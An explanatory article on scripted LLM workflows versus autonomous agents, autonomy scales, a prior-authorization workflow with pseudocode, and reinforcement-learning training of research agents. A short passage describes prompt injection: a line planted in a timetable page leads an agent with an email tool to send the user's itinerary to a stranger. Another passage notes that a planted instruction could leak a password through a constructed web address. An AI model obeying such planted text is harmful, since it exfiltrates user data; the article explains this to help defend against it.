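# Scripted LLM workflows and autonomous AI agents in 2025

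## Workflows, agents and the scaffold around a model

An AI agent, as the software industry has used the term since about 2023, is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task with several steps, such as looking things up, filling in forms, running code and sending messages. Vendors apply the word to systems that work in different ways. In some, a developer sets the order of the steps in advance and the model only supplies the content of each one. In others, the model chooses each step itself after receiving the result of the previous one. The difference affects what a system costs, how it fails and where a person can intervene, but a product's name rarely indicates which kind of system it is.

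### What surrounds the model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. The input text, called the prompt, can include a user's question, the developer's instructions, documents, and a record of the task so far. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. Long tasks exceed this limit, so developers often have software summarise the older material and replace it with the summary.

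Other programs reach the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. A single API call sends a prompt and returns text, which has no effect on its own. To let the model use other systems, the developer describes tools in the prompt, such as one that searches for trains or one that books tickets. The model can then answer with a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies its inputs. Ordinary code outside the model reads the request, carries out the search or booking, and places the result in the next prompt.

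The scaffold, also known as the harness, is all the software that feeds a model its prompts, runs its tool calls and stores the results. It can be very small. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), a study of automatic bug fixing, used a scaffold called mini-swe-agent that gives the model only a command line. In a cycle called the agent loop, the scaffold prompts the model to reason about the next step and write one or more commands, runs them in an isolated environment, returns the output, and starts again. Even this scaffold has some control over the run, because it limits the number of steps. Of the study's 3,068 unsuccessful runs, 820 ended at the limit.

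### Who picks the next step

The usual distinction between workflows and agents comes from *Building effective agents*, a guide that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in December 2024. In a workflow, models and tools run through "predefined code paths", while in an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic calls both "agentic systems" because its customers already used "agent" for either. The guide describes five workflow patterns, the simplest being the prompt chain, where each model call works on the output of the previous one. It describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the guide's clarity in a blog post of the same name. His main complaint about the word "agent" was that most people who use it seem to assume everyone else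 shares their definition.

Take an everyday request: "book me a train and email the itinerary". A workflow might handle it like this.

1. Code sends the request to the model, which returns the origin, destination and date as separate fields.
2. Code queries the timetable and keeps the cheapest direct train on that date.
3. Code shows the user the train and the price, and books it if the user agrees.
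4. Code passes the booking record to the model, which writes the email. Code sends it to the address on file.

An agent might go about it as follows.

1. Code gives the model the request and three tools: search trains, book a ticket, send an email.
2. The model calls the search tool. The result shows that engineering works have closed the direct line.
3. The model searches again with a change of trains, picks a connection and calls the booking tool.
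4. The model calls the email tool, then replies without a further tool call, and the loop ends.

The workflow takes the same path every time, and its developer can test each step separately. If the line is closed, the workflow finds no train and stops, unless someone has written a branch for that case. The agent finds a way around the closure, but it might also book a five-hour detour that no traveller would accept, or send the email before the booking has gone through. A developer can reduce that risk without turning the agent into a workflow by having the scaffold hold every booking call until the user approves it.

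The agent is also more exposed than the workflow to prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or email that a model wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. Suppose someone plants a line in the timetable page asking for the itinerary to be emailed to a stranger. The agent has an email tool and may comply. In the workflow, the model can't choose the address, though planted text that reached the booking record could still corrupt the wording of the email.

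Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents is less sharp in practice. In one pattern that the guide calls a workflow, a central model splits a task into subtasks that nobody listed beforehand and hands them to other model calls. Code fixes the outline, but the model decides much of what happens within it. A workflow can also include a step that is itself a small agent loop. It therefore makes sense to ask whether code or a model picks the next step at each level of such a system, and the answer will probably vary. Anthropic advised starting with neither design, because a single model call with retrieved documents and worked examples is enough for many applications.

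### Training as a separate matter

*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, October 2025), a survey of research on agents, draws a different distinction, between "pipeline-based" and "model-native" systems. The distinction depends on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and each attempt is scored. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

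Sang and colleagues define a pipeline-based agent by the formula

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

The symbol π_θ is the model's policy, which gives the probability of each possible output in a given situation, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The term f_pipeline covers everything people have built by hand around that policy, and a is the resulting action. In the train workflow, the model might rank a first-class fare highest and a price limit in the code might exclude it, so the booking depends on both the model and the code.

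For a model-native agent they write

π_agent ≡ π_θ

The sign ≡ means "is identical to", so the whole agent's policy is the model's policy. The model maps the state of the task directly to an action, and training has tuned it to do well on tasks of that type.

No working product satisfies the identity literally, because some software must still execute the tool calls and can always cut a run short. The identity describes a limit that systems approach as the handwritten part shrinks. A greater problem is that Sang and colleagues' f_pipeline covers a "system workflow or model prompt", so they count ReAct as a pipeline. In ReAct, a prompt tells the model to alternate between written reasoning and tool calls. The model chooses every call, so a ReAct system is an agent under Anthropic's definition.

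Anthropic's definition concerns what picks the next step while the system runs. Sang and colleagues are mostly concerned with whether the ability to pick it came from a prompt or from training. Neither side is mistaken, but the phrase "genuinely agentic" conflates these two criteria, and a system can meet one without meeting the other.

Some systems let the model choose the steps, some use a model specially trained for multi-step tasks, and examples exist of all four combinations. A prompt chain that writes marketing copy and then translates it, one of Anthropic's illustrations, follows fixed steps and needs no special training. Auto-GPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, let the model choose. On the *Auto-GPT* project page, his company, Significant Gravitas, promised that GPT-4 would pursue "whatever goal you set". GPT-4 was a general-purpose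 chat model, and the program around it ran the loop. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced a system whose model plans its own web searches and was trained end to end, on the outcome of whole multi-step tasks.

The remaining combination is a fixed order of steps with a model trained on the whole task. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) implements this combination. In a typical program of this type, a model call writes a search query, a search engine fetches passages, and after a few rounds another model call writes the answer. Program logic determines which call comes next and what text each call receives. The training scores only the final output and credits that score to every model call that contributed to it. With two small open models and three kinds of task, this raised performance by 7%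 on average over the same programs without the training.

| | No training on whole tasks | Training on whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Code picks the next step (workflow)** | A prompt chain that writes copy, then translates it (Anthropic's illustration) | A search program whose model calls Ziems and colleagues trained on the final output |
| **The model picks the next step (agent)** | Auto-GPT in 2023, by Significant Gravitas | Deep research, by OpenAI |

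More often, developers who fine-tune part of a workflow train the model on a single step rather than the whole task. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) at Meta used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model on only the repair step of Agentless Mini, a fixed workflow that finds the faulty files, writes a repair, generates tests and ranks the candidate repairs. A badly formatted answer scored −1, and any other answer scored between 0 and 1 according to how closely its text matched the repair that human developers had accepted. The model then solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, while also handling the other steps, for which it had received no such training.

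*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) varied the scaffold and the training separately for one model on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 41.9% of the issues in Agentless Mini, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, and 49.8% in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold in which the model chooses its own commands. After reinforcement learning on the repair step, it solved 44.3% and 50.8%. Changing the scaffold made more difference than this round of training, though training on a step of the fixed sequence also helped a little in OpenHands. The size of the gap should be treated cautiously, because the experiment covered one model and one benchmark, and the scaffolds differ in more than whether the model picks the next step.

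Products can also move between the cells of the table. AutoGPT, as the project now spells its name, offers a builder in which users connect single-action blocks, and its website compares it with n8n, a tool for assembling workflows. Two products with the same name and purpose can be built differently. Sang and colleagues report that early versions of Google's Deep Research relied on an engineered pipeline, whereas OpenAI's Deep Research ran on a model trained for the work. Because training belongs to the model, a developer can move a system from one column to the other by swapping the model without changing the scaffold's code.

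### Degrees of autonomy

Systems also differ in their degree of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role and illustrates each with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

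1. **Operator.** The user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search queries and summarises a report when asked.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the work. The user can take over at any moment.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which literature to pursue. The user can comment and request changes but has no way to take the controls.
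4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, at a login screen for example, or needs a signature on a consequential action.
5. **Observer.** The agent delivers the finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The model, the tools and the computer are the same in all five versions, which illustrates the main argument that the developer chooses the level of autonomy, even when the model is more capable. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

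Feng and colleagues have more trouble measuring an agent's level of autonomy than defining it. They propose to run the agent on test tasks with no help, add user involvement round by round until its success rate passes a threshold, and assign the level at which it passes. This test measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its capability, while their definition concerns how much involvement the developer built in. An excellent agent with a mandatory approval step could therefore be assigned one level by the test and another by the definition.

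The scale has nonetheless caught on. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five roles and traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the levels to 30 widely used products based on public documentation, without testing their behaviour. It places ordinary chat at level 1, deep research modes at levels 3 to 5, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at 2 to 4, and Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, at 4 to 5.

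Their ratings of business software show why autonomy should be treated separately from the workflow/agent distinction. On many of these platforms, an employee sets up triggers and actions on a visual canvas, and this design stage rates at level 1 or 2. Once deployed, the result often operates at levels 3 to 5, because a new email or a changed database record starts it and it can run to the end without human involvement. A strict workflow can therefore rate at the top of the autonomy scale, far above an agent that picks all its own steps but whose scaffold stops for approval before each one.

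Disagreements about "full autonomy" also come mostly from differing definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but Staufer and colleagues rate several deployed products 5. One of the scales in the compendium reserves its top level for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control. The observer level of Feng and colleagues requires only that the user has no part in the task at hand, so a simple program that files invoices overnight can meet it.

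## How a fixed workflow of prompts runs

Anthropic's guide describes five common patterns for arranging the model calls in a workflow, and Cloudflare's documentation page *Agentic patterns* restates them with sample code. The patterns differ mainly in how much they let the model decide.

### The five patterns

In a prompt chain, code passes an input through a fixed series of model calls and returns the last call's output. The developer can insert a check, which Anthropic calls a gate, between two calls. A program that writes documents might ask for an outline, test whether it meets certain criteria, and only then ask for the full text. Each call handles a simpler task than a single call that does everything, so accuracy should improve, though the chain takes longer to run. A call near the end of a chain can't change a decision made near the start, and Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*,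 a longer guide for companies, advises against chains for work that requires backtracking.

In routing, a model or a conventional classifier gives each incoming request one label from a fixed list, and code sends the request to the prompt and tools for that label, which produce the answer. A support desk might have separate branches for refunds, technical faults and general questions. Developers also route by difficulty, so that a small, cheap model answers the easy questions. The model can choose a branch, but only from those that someone has already built. Requests that fit two labels or none cause problems, such as a request for a refund because of a technical fault.

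In the parallel pattern, code sets the number of model calls, sends them at once, and combines the answers according to a rule. The calls can each handle a different part of the task (Anthropic's term is sectioning) or all attempt the same task (voting). For example, a developer looking for security flaws in a program might run five differently worded reviews. Flagging the program after one complaint catches more flaws than requiring three, but also raises more false alarms. The pattern fails when one part of the task needs the result of another, or when two answers contradict each other and the code has no rule for resolving the conflict. Voting also helps less than it seems to if every call goes to the same model and the model repeats the same mistake.

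In a workflow that pairs a generator with an evaluator, the model makes one more decision, because the evaluating model determines when the work is finished, up to any limit the developer has set. Given a task with stated criteria, one call drafts an answer, a second either accepts the draft or returns comments, and code repeats the cycle. Anthropic's longer guide gives an example that produces software documentation, typically in two to four rounds. The cycle helps little if the criteria are vague or the evaluating model lacks knowledge of the subject, and it wastes money if the first draft was already good enough.

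In the remaining pattern, an orchestrator with workers, a central model splits up the task itself. This suits work such as a change to a large program that might affect two files or twenty. Code starts a worker call for each subtask, and the central model merges the results. On a diagram this looks like the parallel pattern, but the model writes new subtasks for each input instead of using ones the developer wrote. The pattern typically fails when the model writes a poor list of subtasks, because the result can lack something the list omitted even if every worker does its part well.

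A small change to the code can turn this pattern into an agent. If the code calls the central model once to list the subtasks and once to merge the results, the order of the stages is fixed and the system is a workflow. If the code instead returns the workers' results to the central model and lets it issue more subtasks until it marks the task as finished, the system is an agent loop whose tools are other model calls. Anthropic has classified the pattern both ways. Its 2024 guide lists it as a workflow, while the longer guide gives "orchestrator" as one name for a multi-agent system in which a supervising agent chooses which subagents to call.

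### Insurance approval as a workflow

American health insurers pay for some scans, drugs and operations only if the doctor gets permission first, a procedure called prior authorization. Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) describe it in *χ-Bench*, a test of AI agents on health administration. A nurse at the insurer checks the request against the insurer's written criteria and can approve it, ask for more information or pass it to a physician. A refusal can lead to an appeal.

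*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with the developers of 20 systems. One of these, case C01, helps clinicians prepare these requests and get them approved. It looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, always in that order. An agent decides how to complete each step, so C01 is a workflow made of small agent loops. Another model call scores the system's confidence in each response. Experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest.

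The pseudocode below follows that outline. Its prompts, data fields, thresholds and patient are illustrative, and single model calls stand in for C01's agents.

```
ask(prompt, data, check):
    try at most twice:
        answer = model(prompt, data)
        if check(answer) passes: return answer
    stop, and pass the case to a nurse

# 1. Coverage lookup
order = ask(EXTRACT, referral, no_empty_fields)
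plan  = insurer_database(order)
if plan is missing or inactive: stop, and pass the case to a nurse

# 2. Medical necessity review
policy   = policies[order.insurer, order.procedure]
findings = for each criterion in policy, in parallel:
               ask(CRITERION, criterion + chart, quotation_is_in_chart)
if findings do not satisfy policy.rule: stop, and pass the case to a nurse

# 3. Risk identification
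ratings = ask(DOCUMENTS, policy.documents + chart, every_document_rated)
if any rating is not "sufficient": stop, and pass the case to a nurse

# Confidence score
score = ask(JUDGE, order + findings + ratings, is_between_0_and_1)
if score < 0.8 or random() < 0.05: pass the case to an expert
else: give the finished request to a nurse to send
```

If a doctor refers a patient for an MRI scan of the lower back, the first prompt might read: "From this referral, extract the insurer, member number, name, date of birth, diagnosis code and procedure code. Write null where the referral gives no value." The model replies with structured output, which is text in a fixed format that code can read field by field.

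```
{"insurer": "Northfield Health", "member_id": "NH-40127",
 "name": "J. Moreno", "birth_date": "1979-03-08",
 "diagnosis": "M54.16", "procedure": "72148"}
```

Code checks that no field is empty, looks the patient up and checks that the plan is active. The simulated insurer website in *HealthAdminBench* (2026) takes much the same details: member number, name and date of birth. *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a dataset of conversations about insurance coverage, similarly marks the questions about individual drugs as not applicable if the insurer has no record of the patient or the plan is inactive. Ms Moreno's plan is active, so the run continues.

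For the medical necessity review, code fetches the insurer's policy on this scan, already split into separate criteria. A model can do the splitting, once per policy. *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (2025) describes a system that matches patients to clinical trials and uses one model call to split each trial's entry requirements. Once it has the policy's criteria, the code sends one model call per criterion, all at the same time. One prompt might read: "Criterion 4.2(b): at least six weeks of physiotherapy in the past six months. Using only the attached chart, answer met, not met or unclear, and quote the sentence that supports your answer."

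```
{"criterion": "4.2(b)", "status": "met",
 "quotation": "Completed eight weeks of physiotherapy without improvement.",
 "document": "Progress note, 12 May"}
```

The check is a plain text search for the quotation in the chart. It catches an invented quotation but not a genuine one that the model misunderstood. If the eight weeks of physiotherapy were for a shoulder injury, this answer would still pass. Code then applies the policy's rule, which may require all the criteria or any one of them.

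In this version, the risk C01 identifies is that the insurer sends the request back for lack of paperwork. Pan and colleagues don't specify which risks it identifies. The prompt includes an instruction to rate each required document as sufficient, insufficient or absent, a scale that Chen and colleagues also use.

```
{"progress note": "sufficient", "imaging report": "sufficient"}
```

Both documents pass, and the last call returns a confidence of 0.93. Code copies the member number and other administrative details from the database into the request, then sends the finished request to a nurse. Taking these details from the database is consistent with *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), which found model-written letters clinically strong but identified six categories of administrative content that should come from data outside the model.

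Because the sequence is in code, a run can't skip the document review, as an agent might. Among 5,886 failed runs on χ-Bench, where agents managed whole cases, Chen and colleagues attributed 18.7% to a skipped step and 13.2% to a misreading of the policy's criteria. A script largely prevents skipped steps, provided the developer has included them, but does much less to prevent misreading, which happens inside a model call.

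### Counting the calls

If the policy has *n* criteria, a run that passes every check makes *n* + 3 calls: one to read the referral, *n* to test the criteria, one to rate the documents and one to score confidence. Since `ask` allows two attempts, a run can make at most 2(*n* + 3) calls. Chen and colleagues classify a review as easy with up to five criteria, moderate with six to nine and hard with ten or more.

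| Criteria in the policy | Calls if every check passes first time | Most calls possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 | 11 | 22 |
| 12 | 15 | 30 |

The delay depends on how many model calls must run one after another. The calls for the criteria run in parallel, so there are only four sequential stages, however long the policy is. If each call takes ten seconds, they add about 40 seconds, or 80 if every stage needs a second attempt.

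Vendors charge by the token, a fragment of text. Sending a 20,000-token chart in eight criterion calls and the document call uses 180,000 input tokens, not counting any other text. A developer could test all eight criteria in one call and send the chart twice instead of nine times, but according to Anthropic, models generally do better when each consideration gets its own call. Either way, the developer can calculate the cost before using the workflow on any patients.

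C01, as Pan and colleagues describe it, is a little less predictable, because each of its three steps contains an agent that can make as many calls as it needs. If each step were capped at ten calls, no case could take more than 31, including one for the confidence score. Without a script, the number of steps can vary widely. On the same 75 tasks, Chen and colleagues' combinations of model and scaffold averaged from 15 to 142 steps, though some of the short runs had crashed. A delay of a few minutes matters little for C01, because it runs in the background and the alternative is to wait for a busy member of staff.

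### A case outside the flowchart

*BABA-Bench* (2026), a set of test cases for agents that act on behalf of patients, includes one about a woman who needs mobility equipment. She reports coverage under Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance, but her file lists a different insurer. The correct course is to find out which plan is active and which pays first, confirm this with the insurer, correct the record, check for any secondary coverage, and only then order the equipment.

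Suppose the same thing happens with the back patient, and the referral carries the insurer from her old file. If that plan has lapsed, the database shows it as inactive, the check fails and a nurse corrects the error. But a patient can have two active plans, one of which pays first. If the referral names the insurer that pays second, the lookup succeeds and code fetches that insurer's policy. The model correctly tests the chart against the policy's criteria and rates the documents it requires. The confidence score may well be high, because the data that reaches the last call contains no contradictions. A nurse then sends the request to the wrong insurer.

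The program will not detect the error. Pan and colleagues note that insurance agents get feedback only from delayed consequences, such as financial losses or a late approval for the patient, so the clinic might learn of the error weeks later. The developer can then add a question about other coverage and a branch for patients with two plans, but will need to add another branch for the next unforeseen case.

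An agent with access to both insurers' databases might resolve the conflict without such a branch. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, the best combination of model and scaffold completed only 28.0% of cases.

### Failures specific to scripted control flow

The wrong insurer got through because of a missing branch. The pseudocode also lacks a branch for procedures that have no policy in the library. For these, the lookup in `policies` fails and the program halts with an error. This kind of gap is much better, because someone will probably notice it the same day. Developers often add a default branch that sends anything unexpected to a person, but it only works for cases that code can recognise as unexpected.

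Information also gets lost between steps. Each call receives only what the code passes to it, and structured output omits anything that has no field. If the referral mentions new weakness in the patient's leg and asks for an urgent decision, `order` has no field for the urgency, so the request goes out as routine. A mismatch between two models can cause similar problems. In a pipeline that turns written descriptions into optical circuits, one stage combined GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) traced 46% of that stage's failures to GPT-4o's output, which included incomplete lists of components.

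Structured output is still worth using despite these drawbacks. According to *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), pipelines without clear roles and checks did worse than one competent model working alone, and structured handoffs reliably improved accuracy. Adding a free-text field for any other information the next step needs is a simple precaution.

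An early error does more harm than a late one because every later step builds on it. In the same experiments, most of the failures from which a pipeline could not recover began with a flawed plan in the first step. GPT-4o's plans introduced an error in 11.02% of code-generation cases, but in 40.49% of cases on AgiEval, a set of exam questions. Routing carries a similar risk. *EAIR* (2026) tested groups of models arranged as company workflows, and in 149 of 240 runs the case bypassed the only reviewer that had the relevant policy. A later step can still stop such a failure, but may not do so often. In another *EAIR* test, on confidential staff data, a model that relayed specialists' answers passed on 70 of their 73 disclosures.

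*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) reports that 51.3% of the issues that Agentless, a fixed pipeline for repairing software, failed to solve involved an error in the first step, locating the fault. Two agents, which let the model choose its own steps, went wrong later, while testing and revising their repairs, in 49.1% and 51.7% of their failed issues. Letting the model go back and revise its work seems to move many of the errors to this later stage. Agentless has no such stage, so it can't fail there, but it also can't detect that it has edited the wrong file.

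A fixed set of steps may also not suit the request at all. If the insurer has already refused the scan and offers the doctor a phone call with one of its physicians, the doctor needs a short case against the stated reason for refusal. The workflow will instead look up coverage, test all the criteria again and assemble a second request, even though every step works as designed. A router as the first step could separate refusals from new requests, but the refusals would then need a second workflow.

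### Visual workflow builders

Many people build workflows without writing code. In a visual builder such as n8n, the user connects blocks with lines on a canvas. A trigger block starts the run. Other blocks call a model, query a database, test a condition or send a message, and each passes its output along the line to the next. The drawing serves the same purpose as the pseudocode above. C01's sequence would need a block for each lookup and model call, a condition block for each check and a line from each condition to a nurse.

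Missing branches are easy to overlook on a canvas that shows the normal path. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined 6,003 n8n workflows and found that only 1,829 (30%) used any of the platform's error-handling mechanisms. It could link that handling to a model's output in only 684 workflows (11%), and the handling was usually minimal. The method was conservative and probably missed workflows that use an ordinary condition block to send doubtful answers to a person. Even so, most of these workflows appear to have no planned response when a model call goes wrong. Error handling also tends to catch only blocks that fail outright or return text that code can't read, so it would have missed the request to the wrong insurer.

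## How a model is trained to plan and act by itself

The insurance workflow sent its request to the wrong company because nobody had written a branch for patients with two plans. An agent doesn't need that branch, but its model must choose the next step well dozens of times in a row. Chat models learn this skill only partly from answering questions, so in 2025 some developers tried to teach it by training models on whole tasks.

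### One run of the agent loop

Tongyi DeepResearch is a freely available model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab that researches questions on the web. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) includes examples of the questions the developers used to train it. Here is one, much condensed: An officer who governed a territory in western North America also commanded a mounted regiment there at the time of a great mineral discovery. His report on the discovery led to a commemorative coin. The army later renamed the regiment, and in the 1930s exchanged it for another. What was the other regiment? The answer is the 12th Cavalry Regiment.

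An agent might reach that answer as follows.

1. The scaffold gives the model its goal, which is the question, and a description of the tools. Tongyi DeepResearch has five: web search, a page reader, Google Scholar, a Python interpreter and a file parser.
2. The model writes a thought, that the mineral is probably Californian gold, and then an action, a search for military governors of California.
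3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the prompt. One of the governors is Stephen Kearny, a former commander of the 1st Dragoons.
4. The model revises its plan. Kearny left California in 1847 and the gold discovery came in 1848, so it looks up his successor, Richard Mason. Mason commanded the same regiment, and the model searches for what became of it.
5. After a few more searches, the model finds that the 12th Cavalry took the regiment's place in its division. It writes an answer instead of another tool call, and the scaffold stops the loop.

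The Tongyi team writes such a run as a sequence of thoughts (τ), actions (a) and observations (o), which are the results of the actions:

H_T = (τ_0, a_0, o_0, …, τ_T, a_T)

The last action, a_T, is the answer. At each step *t*, the model produces its next thought and action according to

τ_t, a_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1})

Here H_{t−1} is everything that has happened so far, π is the model's policy, and ~ means that the model draws at random according to the probabilities the policy assigns. The formula does not set the number of steps or their order. The plan exists only as text in the thoughts, and the model revises it by writing a different thought after a new observation. Because the draw is random, two runs on the same question can take different routes, and training depends on this variety.

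The history grows with every page the model reads and can exceed the context window. Tongyi DeepResearch therefore has a second mode, in which the model keeps a running report and sees only the question, that report, and its latest action and result. This lets a run continue for much longer, but any detail the model leaves out of the report is lost unless it searches again. In the developers' tests, the scaffold stopped every run at 128 tool calls.

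### Why demonstrations are not enough

Prompting alone, as in ReAct, can get a capable chat model to follow this loop. Sang and colleagues argue that the model is then copying the form of multi-step work without having learned which steps succeed. They blame the text that models first train on, which has plenty of questions and answers but few records of the steps in between. For example, an article on regimental history names the 12th Cavalry but doesn't list the searches, wrong guesses and abandoned pages that led the writer there.

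Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce demonstrations of complete runs of a task. Demonstrations by people are expensive and often impractical for long research tasks. Another model can produce them more cheaply, but Sang and colleagues point out that their quality then depends on what that model can already do.

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to check the result. The developer chooses a task with a checkable outcome, such as the regiment question, and an environment for the model to act in, which can be the live web or a simulation of it. The model attempts the task many times, running the loop to the end each time. Each attempt earns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Training then updates the model to favour the successful attempts and moves on to the next batch of tasks. Nobody has to tell the model to check when Kearny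 left California, because if it succeeds more often when it checks dates, the updates make it check them more often.

### The group-relative advantage

The update has to compare each reward with something, because a correct answer to an easy question carries less information than a correct answer to a hard one. An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network called a critic to estimate how well the model should do. DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs no critic, since it compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. According to *OR Else* (2026), this saves the cost of training and storing the critic. The advantage of attempt *i* is

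A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_i is the attempt's reward, and mean(R) and std(R) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the regiment question and only one is correct. The mean reward is 1/4 = 0.25. The variance is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433.

| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
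|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12th Cavalry | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 7th Cavalry | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 5th Cavalry | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 2nd Cavalry | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update raises the probability of everything the model wrote in attempt 1 and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the other three. A limit restricts how far the probabilities can move at once. Some software divides by three instead of four when calculating the standard deviation, which changes the advantages to 1.5 and −0.5.

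If two of the four attempts had been correct, the advantages would be 1 for the correct attempts and −1 for the wrong ones. If all four had been correct, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO, because the model spends computing time on questions that are far too easy or far too hard but learns nothing from them.

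Dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If one of 16 attempts succeeds, that attempt has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each successful attempt if half succeed. Tongyi DeepResearch's developers use a version without the division. The advantages are then 0.94 and 0.5, so a rare success still counts for more, but less than twice as much.

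In either version, every step of an attempt gets the same advantage, so training makes a pointless search in attempt 1 more likely along with the good ones, and a sensible search in attempt 2 less likely. Over many attempts these errors should mostly cancel out, because pointless searches turn up in failures too. This is one reason the method needs so many attempts.

### OpenAI's Deep Research

OpenAI launched Deep Research in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. It spends 5 to 30 minutes on a request and returns a report with citations. Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, described its origins about three weeks later in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Roughly a year earlier, OpenAI had been successfully training models to reason through mathematics and science problems. Fulford and a colleague, Yash Patil, wanted to apply the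 same training to the kind of online research people do at work.

OpenAI's Deep Research team made its first demonstration without training a model. It prompted existing models to show colleagues what the product could look like. The team chose web browsing partly because an agent that only reads raises fewer safety concerns than one that can take actions. This account comes from Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, a talk summary drafted by a language model and lightly revised by an editor.

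OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes how the company trained an early version of o3, its most advanced reasoning model at the time, on browsing tasks created for the purpose. Some tasks had a known correct answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of points for grading. Another model reasoned in writing, then graded each response against the answer or rubric. Training on these tasks taught the o3 model to search, click, scroll and read files, to run calculations in Python, and to combine material from many websites. OpenAI says it also learned to plan a sequence of steps and to backtrack in response to the information it found.

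On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, Deep Research scored 26.6%, compared with 9.1% for o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. Much of that gap could come from Deep Research's ability to browse and run code during the test. On GAIA, a set of practical questions that call for browsing and other tools, it led the previous best system by much less, 67.4% to 63.6%. Many of GAIA's answers had leaked online, so OpenAI blocked several websites to keep the model from finding them.

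Tobin came to prefer training after working at a startup before he rejoined OpenAI. He had built agents there as a graph of operations, with language models at some of the nodes and a person deciding the overall order. This quickly produced a prototype, but it broke down in real use because nobody could anticipate every situation and add a branch for it. The models also made poor decisions at the nodes, since they had been trained only on tasks similar to these. Because "you get what you optimize for", as Tobin put it, training on the final outcome addresses both problems.

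In the Sequoia Capital interview, Fulford still recommends fixed structure for a specific and predictable workflow, and Tobin says that hard rules, such as never letting the model touch a certain database, belong in code. Deep Research's scaffold has such a rule, which prevents the model from constructing arbitrary web addresses, so a planted instruction can't make it leak a user's password in one.

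The case for training is plausible, but Fulford and Tobin were also promoting their own product. OpenAI's announcement does not compare the agent with the same model inside a hand-built graph, and Fulford credits much of the analytical ability to o3 itself. The difference between the specialised agent and the general model soon narrowed, because OpenAI trained the released o3 with the same tools and browsing data. Fulford says this is why o3 searches well. In July 2025 OpenAI offered a version of the product with a visual browser, and since February 2026 users have been able to connect other apps, restrict searches to trusted sites and interrupt a run to redirect it.

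### Tongyi DeepResearch

OpenAI has not published its training data or the size of its model. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch team released its model and described each stage of its training. The team started from a Qwen model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token.

In the first stage, mid-training, the model learns to predict the next token, as in ordinary language-model training. The text consists largely of synthetic records of agents at work: questions, opening plans, reasoning over messy search results, and choices between possible next steps. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* that the lab added this stage because a general-purpose model that goes straight to fine-tuning must learn how agents behave and how to match expert demonstrations at the same time. They argue that these aims conflict.

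Supervised fine-tuning came next, using complete runs by strong open models after the poor runs had been filtered out. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model, describes a similar start with a few thousand examples before reinforcement learning. The examples give the model a reasonable first policy. Without one, the model might rarely succeed, and when every attempt in a group fails, there is no advantage to learn from.

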